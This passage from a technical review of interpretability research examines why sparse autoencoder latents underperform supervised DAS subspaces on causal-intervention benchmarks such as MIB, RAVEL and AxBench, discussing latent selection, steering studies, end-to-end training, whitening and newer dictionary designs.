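The result of a swap depends on the decoder directions, the values that the encoder computes, and the choice of latents. Any one of them can ruin the swap while the other two are fine. In the earlier example with Paris and Tokyo, the aim was to raise the continent value from 2 to 7 and keep the language value at 1. The table compares the dictionary from that example with three variants that contain a latent pointing exactly along the continent direction:

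| What is wrong | What the swap does | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Swaps the continent latent, which rises from 0 to 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Decoder directions | Swaps "European cities" and "Asian cities", the best pair in the original dictionary | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Encoder values | Swaps the continent latent, but the encoder gives Tokyo 3 instead of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Selection | Swaps the "Japanese" latent instead of the continent latent | 2 | 6 |

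A better search fixes a selection failure. To fix an encoder failure, researchers can keep the decoder directions and compute the values another way. Only a decoder failure requires a new dictionary.

The dictionary needs a set of latents that together change the variable by the right amount and change little else. It isn't enough for the decoder directions to span the variable's subspace, because in a wide dictionary they almost always do. Activations in Gemma-2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and 16,384 random directions would almost certainly span all of them. Any DAS swap can therefore be written as a weighted sum of decoder directions, but a mask can't set the weights, because each latent contributes whatever difference the encoder computed.

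### Latents that write a variable but don't read it

Researchers often judge a dictionary by its decoder alone, counting a feature as recovered if some decoder direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* shows that this can be misleading, using the toy model described earlier, which represents 22 features well in eight dimensions. The matching latent never fired when its feature was present for 2 of the 22 recovered features in a well-trained SAE, and for 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. Some of these silent latents had a similarity of up to 0.9998 with their feature.

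In the well-trained SAE, the cause was that the toy model places some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, for example at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. A latent with the direction $(1, 0)$ matches both if we ignore the sign, but its value can't be negative, so it fires for one feature and stays at zero for the other. Removing the latent has no effect on an input that contains only the second feature, but subtracting the latent's direction from the activation writes that feature cleanly. All five such pairs behaved this way. In the poorly trained SAE, which allowed a fixed number of active latents, most of the silent latents were silent because other latents filled those slots.

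If a latent is zero on both the base and source inputs, swapping its value in an interchange intervention changes nothing, even if the mask includes it. A researcher can still use the latent's direction by setting its value by hand.

Evidence from real models is limited. The same study checked 83 concepts against a public SAE for GPT-2 Small and matched only seven of them to a decoder direction, and one of those seven latents did not activate. A few decoder directions were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which suggests that most of the 83 had no latent of their own. Decoder failures therefore look more common than encoder failures in this dictionary, although a poor estimate of a concept's direction would also prevent a match.

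Researchers could measure encoder failures in MIB directly by taking the latents that the mask selected, ignoring the encoder, and swapping the whole subspace that their decoder directions span, as DAS does with its own subspace. A large improvement would mean that the encoder had failed to capture the variable correctly. Engels and colleagues bypassed the encoder in a similar way when they edited the model's representation of the days of the week.

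### Causal sparse distillation

One can test whether good latents exist by starting from a subspace that is known to work. Two 2026 workshop papers, *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* and *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, do this with causal sparse distillation (CSD). DAS first finds a subspace, the teacher. CSD then searches a fixed, pretrained SAE for a small set of latents, the student, whose swaps have the same effects as the teacher's. CSD measures the share of the teacher's performance that the student retains.

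A high share means that suitable latents exist, so if another method scores badly with the same dictionary, its selection is at fault. A low share is harder to interpret, since CSD may have missed suitable latents that do exist. To see how often that happens, the researchers built 16 artificial test settings in which they knew the correct latents. The hard settings included distractors, which are latents that tend to be active together with the correct ones. In these hard settings, CSD with a sparsity penalty found exactly the right set (F1 = 1.00). DBM failed, as did a simpler method that compares average latent values with and without the variable.

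This is a reason for caution about MIB, which selects latents with DBM, but a mask can contain the wrong latents and still make a good swap. Swapping a distractor that has no effect on the answer does no harm, and MIB does not penalize masks for extra units. DBM's failure to identify the correct set lowers IIA only if the extra latents carry information that the swap should preserve, or if the mask leaves out latents that the swap needs.

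Two properties of the decoder, measured before CSD runs, predict how well it will do. One is the cosine similarity between the teacher's subspace and the space spanned by the best-matching decoder directions. The other is the decoder's stable rank,

$$\frac{\|W_{\text{dec}}\|_F^2}{\|W_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of the decoder matrix, from largest to smallest. It is 1 if all the decoder directions lie along one line, and equals the number of dimensions if they cover the space evenly.

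The researchers held out one combination of model, layer and dictionary at a time, fitted a regression on these two numbers to the rest, and used it to predict the held-out one. Across the Gemma and Qwen combinations in which DAS itself worked, the predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.95). When they held out a whole model at a time, the $R^2$ was still 0.80. Predictions from model size alone had an $R^2$ of −2.00, meaning their total squared error was three times that of always guessing the average.

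The selection method was the same throughout, so most of the variation in these results comes from how the dictionary's directions relate to the variable's subspace. This suggests decoder failures wherever the student does badly. For example, at one site in a 27-billion-parameter model, DAS worked but CSD found no small set of latents that reproduced its effect.

On multiple-choice questions, the latents that CSD chose did better than random sets of the same size, at least at sites where DAS worked, so those dictionaries contain latents that matter for the task. But on RAVEL's city attributes, random latents sometimes did as well as the chosen ones. Both papers conclude that retaining a high share of the teacher's performance doesn't show that the selected latents mean anything.

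The scoring of city attributes may explain part of this. In MIB, DAS averages 57 on the country attribute in Gemma-2, while an edit that does nothing scores about 50, so a useless set of latents would retain 88% of DAS's score. An edit that does nothing scores lower on the position of the correct option, because most swaps there should change the answer. Retaining a high share of DAS's score on that variable is therefore better evidence that the latents carry it.

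### Dictionaries with random parts

RAVEL scores for SAEs have a similar weakness. Besides the artificial data described earlier, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while holding some of their weights at or near random values. If an SAE's score depends on what it has learned, these restrictions should lower it sharply. They tried three:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
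- A frozen encoder keeps its random directions, and only the decoder and the firing thresholds learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives RAVEL scores, averaged over three random seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents. A trained mask selected the latents to swap in each case.

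| SAE | Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2 2B, layer 19 | Llama-3 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the paper's headline comparison, the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 and the fully trained SAE scores 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that any given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of even one decoder direction. They infer that the score doesn't depend on learning the model's features.

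That inference is too strong, because training can still change a soft-frozen direction substantially. The direction can be $0.8r + 0.6w$, where $r$ is the random starting direction and $w$ is any direction perpendicular to it. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. Training can therefore align $w$ almost exactly with the feature, which gives the soft-frozen direction a similarity of about 0.6 with it.

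The scores also fall as this freedom shrinks. Raising the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the best possible match with a feature from 0.6 to 0.44 and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.71. At a required similarity of 0.95, the best match is 0.31 and the score is 0.68. With a fully frozen decoder, the score is 0.56. The standard deviations between seeds are 0.03 to 0.05, so only the last drop is clearly larger than the noise, but we would expect this trend if learned directions mattered.

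An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on this test, so a fully frozen decoder hardly improves on no edit, while a trained SAE clearly does at layer 12. At the other two sites, even the trained SAEs score barely above 0.5. None of the dictionaries could edit the attributes there, so the near-ties are little evidence of what training contributes. Perhaps the later layers have already read the city's attributes from the token that the test edits.

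*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) finds that RAVEL does detect more severe damage. An intact Gemma Scope dictionary for the same layer scores 0.696. Shuffling its decoder, so that each latent writes another latent's direction, made the score collapse, as did replacing the SAE with a random one that had the same number of active latents. Tests that only read latent values, such as sparse probing, didn't detect the shuffled decoder.

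The shuffled decoder contains the same directions as the original, so the collapse shows that directions are of no use without matching values. However, this version of RAVEL doesn't restore the reconstruction error, so a shuffled decoder destroys the activation even before any swap, and that alone would ruin the score. The same problem affects the frozen SAEs to a lesser degree. At layer 12, the trained SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations, and the frozen decoder only 43%. Poor reconstruction doesn't fully explain the frozen SAEs' scores, though, because a frozen decoder with directions drawn to resemble the activations explained 57% of the variance and scored no better.

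A dictionary could get a RAVEL score of 0.72 even if none of its latents is closely aligned with the attribute, because the mask can include any number of latents, and many loosely aligned ones can add up to a reasonable edit. If SAEs get their city scores this way, the dictionary may not contain a small set of correct latents for a better search to find.

### AxBench and the steering dispute

Most arguments about badly chosen latents come from research on steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to a model's activations as it writes, to try to make a concept appear in the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAE latents with supervised methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers in Gemma-2 2B and two in Gemma-2 9B. The concepts came from public descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model had written each description after seeing text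 that activates the latent.

For every concept, the supervised methods had 144 training examples, half of them with the concept and half without. The researchers then gave the steered model ten ordinary instructions and tried 14 steering strengths. They used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the rest to score it. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

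$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. A separate test measured detection, the ability to tell text that contains the concept from text that doesn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the four sites, the scores were:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
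| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Using labels to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best supervised methods. The dictionaries evidently often contained a latent that tracked the concept better than the one whose description matched it. But the latents chosen with labels steered no better. The gap between detection and steering was even clearer for linear probes, which were among the best methods at detection but steered worse than SAE latents. A direction that detects a concept well may steer poorly, so labels help with steering only if the selection takes the effect on the output into account.

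Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a way to do that. They first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the latent should promote most. Then they strengthen the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and record the rank $r$ and probability $p$ of the most likely of those tokens. The latent's output score is the increase in

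$$\Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. They also compute an input score, which is the share of the tokens activating the latent most strongly that appear among the same 20.

Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. In early layers, most have high input scores and almost no output score, while in late layers the reverse is true. One latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B fires on the word "primary" and has an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 promotes "hair" without firing on that word, and amplifying it moderately makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

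On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench reported 0.630 and 0.401 for ReFT-r1 at these layers. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published SAE scores, but the improvement over their own unfiltered run was 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31.

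The filter also removes a concept when it removes that concept's latent, so the filtered average covers only concepts whose latent passed. The averages for ReFT-r1 and the other methods, copied from AxBench, cover all the concepts. The result shows that some latents steer well and that a test that takes little compute can identify them, but it doesn't show that one can find a good latent for a concept chosen in advance, which MIB requires.

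### Selecting latents with labelled text

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got SAEs closer to the fine-tuning baseline in *Steering LLMs?* by using labels to name the latents. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, such as "baseball". For each latent-tag pair, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the latent fired predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs for each forum.

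With these latents, steering in Gemma-2 9B scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several forums, though below prompting. Dropping the output-score filter made the results only slightly worse. So choosing latents by what they detect can work for steering, which seems to contradict AxBench.

The results may differ because AxBench fixes a concept and then looks for a latent, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen search all combinations and keep the tags that some latent matches best. Their concepts also seem easier, since prompting did better on them than on the original descriptions. But easier concepts can't explain the whole improvement, because concept-inclusion ratings rose more for SAEs than for prompting. This closed most of the gap between the two on that measure. The method didn't transfer to Llama-3.1 8B, where they couldn't steer well with Llama Scope, which MIB also uses.

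Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each pair, using 20 responses at every strength. They present this as a departure from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength for each concept, so the two studies differ less on this point than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. The newer study had more responses to choose from.

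Tuning the strength matters because latents differ widely in the strength they need. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested a range of strengths at several layers. In a nine-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of latents at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not respond at any strength tested. A fixed strength would make many usable latents look useless. Interchange interventions don't allow such tuning, because the source activation determines each latent's new value.

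Choosing a single latent may also be part of the problem. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), taking the latents with the highest statistical scores isn't the best way to steer. Latents with directions similar to a trained probe's steered about equally well, which suggests that when a concept is split across several latents, the selection should include the related ones. MIB's masks can already include them.

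### Why steering is an easier test

In one example, Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened a latent for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The response received a 1 for fluency and a 2 for each of the other ratings, for an overall score of 1.5 out of 2. Strengthening the latent introduced its concept but didn't replace any value the model was using to answer the question.

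An interchange intervention has to do more than steering does. To change the position of the correct option from fourth to second, the swap must remove the old value, write the new one and leave the letters unchanged, and only one answer counts as correct. The new value must also come from the encoder's activations on the source prompt. Steering largely bypasses the encoder, so a latent that doesn't activate on the source prompt can steer well and still be useless in a swap. High steering scores are therefore evidence against some decoder and selection failures, but not against encoder failures.

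The names task in GPT-2 Small, technically called indirect object identification (IOI), is closer to an interchange intervention, because each edit has a target activation to reproduce. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the research on this task, reported that SAE latents could perform on par with a supervised dictionary. More specifically, the abstract claims that TopK SAEs almost match the supervised features in the quality of their edits, which is slightly weaker.

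Much of the improvement over previous results came from a low-compute rule for choosing which SAE to edit with. Picking the wrong dictionary, like picking the wrong latents within one, can make SAEs look worse than they are, so a search over dictionaries might raise SAE scores on MIB too. But the names task is easy for SAEs because its attributes vary independently, so parity on that task may not extend to MIB's harder variables.

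### How much better selection could add

AxBench's critics improved SAE scores by selecting latents using labels or their measured effect on the output, instead of written descriptions, which are a weak basis for selection. MIB's masks already use both labels and measured effects, so the large gains in steering are a poor guide to how much better selection would help in MIB. Any remaining improvement there has to come from a better search over the same latents with the same kind of labels.

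For the position of the correct option, we can roughly divide the gap between masked latents and DAS. At the best layers for Gemma-2 on the colour questions, DAS scores 93, a swap of the full activation scores 77 and masked latents score 65. The 12 points between the latents and the full swap could come from reconstruction error, a poor search or both. To close the other 16 points, the dictionary would have to contain a subset of latents that works much better than swapping the full activation. DBM finds a subset of neurons that beats the full swap, but it scores only 84. In Llama-3.1, masked latents score 3 points below the full swap and DAS scores 23 points above it.

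Some of the gap above the full swap could also come from poor selection, since CSD found useful latents for multiple-choice questions and DBM failed on CSD's artificial tests. But DBM did better with neurons, on average, and with the units that Shafran and colleagues learned without labels. Because DBM works reasonably well with these other units, poor selection can't fully explain its results with latents, although it has many more latents to search.

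The case for blaming selection is even weaker for city attributes. If random latents do as well as chosen ones at some sites, a better search would help little there. Results from the frozen dictionaries also suggest that city edits rely on many loosely aligned latents, so the limit is probably the dictionary directions themselves.

Running CSD on MIB would largely settle whether the problem is the dictionary or the selection of latents. The test would use the same dictionaries, layers and prompts as DBM, with random sets of latents as a control. If CSD's latents scored 90 for position in Gemma-2, where DBM's score 65, the dictionary would be good and the earlier selection poor. If they stayed near 65, a better search would be unlikely to help, and the next step would be to change how the dictionary is trained.

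## Do training objectives based on the model's behaviour close the gap?

If SAEs do badly because their loss ignores what the model does with an activation, a loss that accounts for this should help. End-to-end training, which uses a loss based on the language model's output, appears to be the only such objective that has been compared directly with DAS on the same variable. SAEs trained this way scored 35 to 57 points lower than DAS. The evidence for the other objectives in this section comes from comparisons between SAEs.

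### End-to-end training

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the reconstruction loss altogether. They put the SAE's output in place of the activation, let the language model continue, and penalized changes in its output probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\|z\|_1.$$

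Here $y$ stands for the model's original output probabilities and $\hat y$ for the probabilities after the replacement. The KL divergence is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more.

In the earlier multiple-choice example, the SAE left out the position of the correct option because it was too small. But leaving it out changes the model's preference for B over A from +4 to −4. If that preference is a difference in log-probability, B's probability falls from 98% to 2%, and the KL divergence is about 3.9. End-to-end training therefore strongly penalizes an SAE for leaving out the position, but not for leaving out the object or the question's format, which don't affect the answer in that example.

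The results in GPT-2 Small fit this reasoning. End-to-end SAEs increased the model's prediction loss by less than 45% as much as standard SAEs with the same number of active latents. At layer 6, a standard SAE needed 69 active latents on average to keep the increase as small as an end-to-end SAE did with 28. Standard SAEs evidently use many latents for content that hardly affects next-token prediction.

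However, a matching output doesn't guarantee a matching computation. With an end-to-end SAE in place, the activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with a standard SAE. Training with a different random seed also produced quite different latents. The SAE may be using routes through the later layers that the model normally leaves idle, like the dormant neuron in the small network described earlier. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a second version, which also penalizes changes in the later layers' activations:

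$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\big\|\hat h^{(k)} - h^{(k)}\big\|_2^2,$$

where $l$ is the SAE's layer and $L$ is the number of layers. This version preserved the model's predictions about as well as the first. It also kept the later activations much closer to the originals, and its latents were similar across seeds.

Neither version rewards the SAE for separating variables. The two earlier dictionaries for Paris, with and without absorption, both rebuild the activation exactly, so both have a KL divergence of zero, and the one with absorption still has the lower sparsity penalty. End-to-end training can keep a variable that a reconstruction loss would drop, but it doesn't make that variable easier to swap on its own. That may be why the end-to-end SAEs did so badly when Chaudhary and Geiger tested them on cities.

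But end-to-end training may reduce splitting. Braun and colleagues compared each decoder direction with its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. Compared with standard training, the average cosine similarity was 0.17 lower with end-to-end training and 0.04 lower with the second version.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training in that study. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got similar benefits more cheaply by training on reconstruction and changing the loss only for the last 25 million tokens:

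$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big),$$

with $\alpha$ reset at every step so that the two terms have the same size. This removed 20% to 50% of the increase in prediction loss that the SAE caused.

Other fixes, such as adding small trainable adapters to the language model, gave similar benefits, and combining them with the fine-tuning added little. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights produced more than half the improvement. Such a small correction could hardly add many missing variables to the dictionary. Much of the damage to the model's predictions instead seems to come from a simple error that many methods can correct.

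On SAEBench, the fine-tuning substantially raised RAVEL scores for SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty, but lowered their scores on removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. The RAVEL improvement is hard to interpret because SAEBench doesn't add the reconstruction error back in, so scores may have risen because the fine-tuned SAE's output does less damage to the model.

### Using gradients to choose latents

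A less drastic option is to keep the reconstruction loss and use the model's gradients to decide which latents may fire. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that the effect of changing an activation by a given amount can vary a thousandfold depending on the direction. The gradient of the language model's prediction loss was usually a better guide to the effect than the size of the change. Where a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the largest values, their version, the g-SAE, keeps the $k$ with the largest

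$$z_j\big(1 + \beta\,|d_j\cdot\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}|\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the prediction loss and $\beta$ is a constant, which they set to 100,000.

Suppose the SAE in the multiple-choice example may use only two latents. TopK keeps the object (5) and the format (3) and drops the position (0.8), because it selects the largest values. When B is correct, the gradient of the prediction loss has a magnitude of about 0.18 along the position direction and zero along the other two. The position's score is then about 14,000, so the g-SAE keeps the position and drops the format.

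In GPT-2 Small, g-SAEs damaged the model's predictions slightly less than TopK SAEs with the same sparsity. With 32 active latents, 34% of the g-SAE's latents had stopped firing, compared with 43% of the TopK SAE's. When Olmo and colleagues steered with the latents, the average g-SAE latent raised the probability of the tokens it pointed towards by more than five times as much as the average TopK latent. The strongest latents of each type were about equally strong, but fewer of the g-SAE's latents had no effect. Like other steering results, this one is only weak evidence about interchange interventions.

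Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use gradients between training runs to decide which latents to carry over. Starting from a public Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2 2B, they repeat four steps:

1. For each token, multiply a latent's value by the gradient of the prediction loss along its decoder direction, and ignore the sign.
2. Give each latent a high percentile of these products, such as the 99th, as its score. Only latents in the smallest part of the Matryoshka SAE are eligible.
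3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Train a new Matryoshka SAE that uses this core in every reconstruction. Copy and freeze the core's encoder directions, and relearn everything else.

After seven cycles, the last two cores shared 197 latents. New SAEs built around these latents beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench metrics.

Each cycle still minimises reconstruction error, so the model's behaviour affects only the choice of encoder directions. The scoring also works against rare variables. If a latent is active on fewer than 1% of tokens, the 99th percentile of its products is zero, so it can't enter the core however strongly it affects the answer when it is active. A latent for European cities could easily be that rare in ordinary text.

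Two other designs model what a component computes rather than what an activation contains. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output using a few active latents, so its training doesn't reward encoding content that the MLP ignores. The SAE relative behind the 36 + 59 result was a transcoder. A Jacobian SAE trains one dictionary on the MLP's input and another on its output, with a penalty that encourages each output latent to depend on only a few input latents. Both losses cover only a single MLP layer, so they don't measure whether the rest of the model uses that layer's output. MIB's swaps on cities and multiple-choice questions take place in the residual stream, so latents from these designs can't simply replace an SAE's latents there.

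### Preserving what a linear readout can recover

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) trains SAEs to preserve the information that a simple classifier or regression could read from the activations. The "decoder" in the title is that classifier or regression, not the part of the SAE that reconstructs the activation.

Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be $n$ activations, and let $y$ assign a target number to each, such as 1 if the second option is correct and 0 otherwise. Ridge regression is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, whose strength is $\lambda$. When we fit it to these targets, its predictions are $K_X y$, where

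$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top.$$

We can fit a second regression on the SAE's reconstructions $\hat X$. The distortion for this target is the squared difference between the two regressions' predictions, $\|K_Xy - K_{\hat X}y\|^2$.

Two SAEs can have the same error and sparsity but preserve different readouts. Suppose there are only two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and $\lambda = 0.5$. One SAE reconstructs the first as $(1.5, 0)$ and the second exactly. The other reconstructs the first exactly and the second as $(0, 1.5)$. Each uses one active latent per activation and has a total squared error of 0.25. If the target is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, the regression's prediction for the first activation is 0.5 from the originals, 0.69 from the first SAE's reconstructions and 0.5 from the second's. If the targets are swapped, the first SAE preserves the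 readout and the second distorts it.

Deshpande adds the distortion to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\frac{\|X-\hat X\|^2}{\|X\|^2} + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_y\|K_Xy-K_{\hat X}y\|^2}{\sum_y\|K_Xy\|^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The sums are over targets drawn from a distribution called the task prior. The reconstruction term is still necessary because rotating all the activations together leaves every refitted readout unchanged, but the model's later layers couldn't use the rotated activations.

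The simplest prior treats all possible targets equally and needs no labels. To see what it can change, Deshpande replaces the SAE with any reconstruction that has a limited number of dimensions. If a direction's squared sizes add up to $\sigma^2$ over the batch, omitting it costs $\sigma^2$ in squared error and

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n\lambda}\right)^2$$

in distortion. Both costs increase with size, so both objectives drop the smallest directions first. A prior that favours particular targets multiplies the second cost by a weight, and this can change the order.

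For example, suppose there is room for only one of two directions, with $n\lambda = 1$. The object has $\sigma^2 = 25$ and the position of the correct option has $\sigma^2 = 0.64$. Omitting the object adds 39 times as much squared error as omitting the position, and about six times as much distortion. The position is kept only if its prior weight is more than about six times the object's.

A researcher has to choose that weight. To protect the position, they must name it as a variable and supply its value for each training prompt, which amounts to supervision. These labels contain less information than DAS labels because they describe the prompts, not what the model should output after a swap. But an SAE that keeps the position because of them is no longer evidence of what an unsupervised dictionary can do.

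The prior has some effect in practice. On artificial data, Deshpande specified a subspace of small features in advance and tested new targets from that subspace. The median distortion was 0.176 with squared error alone and 0.133 with the prior. The correct prior reduced distortion by only 14% compared with a control that matched the targets to the wrong examples, so roughly half of the improvement didn't depend on matching them correctly.

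The GPT-2 Small experiments used the prior without labels. In three pairs of SAEs, the new loss reduced distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% with nearly the same reconstruction error. On ordinary text, the reconstructions also changed the model's output slightly less than those of the standard SAEs. On the names task, however, the model's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 points lower with the new SAEs. The model's later layers can't adapt to the reconstruction the way a refitted readout can. The latents also didn't become better concept detectors in the one pair tested on Pythia-160M, where classifiers using five latents did slightly worse. Deshpande leaves causal interventions to future work.

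### Whitening as a test of the variance argument

If SAEs miss variables because those variables are small, we could try rescaling the activations. Whitening subtracts the mean $\mu$, rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$h_{\text{white}} = D^{-1/2}E^\top(h-\mu),$$

where the columns of $E$ are the principal directions and $D$ contains their variances. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.8 and one with a standard deviation of 5 both end up at 1.

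Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained matched SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The table gives the average scores, with the unwhitened result before the slash and the whitened one after it:

| Test | Standard sparsity penalty | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 / 0.772 | 0.837 / 0.794 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.757 / 0.812 | 0.754 / 0.809 |
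| Removing an unwanted cue | 0.176 / 0.271 | 0.311 / 0.304 |
| Affecting one class but not others | 0.021 / 0.098 | 0.141 / 0.152 |

Whitening made both designs better at detecting concepts, even though their reconstructions got worse. In the last two tests, which intervene on latents, it helped the standard design, but TopK's small changes were not statistically significant. Even with whitening, the standard design scored below an unwhitened TopK SAE on both tests, so whitening may partly compensate for weaknesses that TopK doesn't have.

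This also doesn't test the variance argument cleanly, because Sarawatula and Klindt convert the reconstruction back to the original scale before they compute the reconstruction loss. An error along a low-variance direction therefore still adds little to the loss, and only the encoder and the sparsity penalty use whitened values.

Deshpande tested this more directly by penalizing the error in whitened coordinates. If the bias towards large directions were the main problem, this should have preserved more readouts, but distortion was about 12% higher than with squared error alone. The SAEs were not matched for reconstruction error, so the result is only weak evidence against the argument.

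### RAVEL scores of newer dictionaries

RAVEL is closer to the interventions in MIB. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) used RAVEL to test SAEs trained on whitened activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. A BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents scored 0.717 in one configuration and 0.729 with a target of 400 active latents. They also tested Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width, which other researchers had trained without whitening. These scored 0.721 with 176 active latents and 0.749 with 445.

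Whitening therefore has no visible benefit here, but the comparison isn't matched, because the Gemma Scope dictionaries have a different design and were trained on 80 times as much data. Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained BatchTopK SAE, which had about 160 active latents at the same layer, also scored 0.72.

The best RAVEL score for each design and dictionary width was:

| Design | 16,384 | 65,536 | 131,072 | 524,288 |
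|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, whitened | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.751 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka, whitened | 0.731 | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.743 |
| Mean-field, whitened | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.685 |
| BeFOND, whitened | 0.786 | 0.814 | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| Gemma Scope | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.756 |

Matryoshka SAEs have no clear advantage over BatchTopK here, although they did best on RAVEL in Karvonen and colleagues' earlier suite. Whitening or the large number of active latents (400 for the Matryoshka scores in the table) might explain the difference.

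Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, has the highest score at every width, although its training uses no information about the model's later layers or output. It adjusts the latent values over several rounds instead of computing them with an encoder. Each active latent reduces the input to other latents with similar directions, so two latents are less likely to fire for the same content.

BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. With ordinary gradient descent, a feature active on a tenth as many tokens learns about a tenth as fast. BeFOND's update rule largely cancels this effect, which addresses the part of the reconstruction argument about rare features. Like BeFOND, the mean-field baseline computes its latent values over several rounds, but it uses a standard optimizer and scored much lower, so repeated inference alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, BeFOND takes 12 to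 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same amount of data.

Karvonen and colleagues' supervised subspace with a mask scored 0.87 on RAVEL. If the two sets of results are comparable, BeFOND closes more than half the gap between BatchTopK and that method. But no one ran the two side by side, and some of BeFOND's gain could come from less damaging reconstructions.

RAVEL scores can't be compared with MIB's IIA. SAEBench averages cause and isolation over several attributes and entity types at one layer, while MIB reports each variable separately and averages over layers. MIB also restores the reconstruction error, which SAEBench doesn't do. Gemma Scope dictionaries, for example, reach about 0.75 on RAVEL, but their best-layer IIA in MIB is 72 for the continent and 56 for the country. BeFOND's lead of 0.08 over BatchTopK at the largest width therefore isn't equivalent to eight points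 of IIA.

RAVEL also covers only attributes of entities such as cities and people. It has no variable like the position of the correct option, where SAE latents trail DAS the most. A dictionary could therefore match a supervised subspace on RAVEL and still fail on that variable.

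## Do dictionaries of subspaces or partly supervised dictionaries close the gap?

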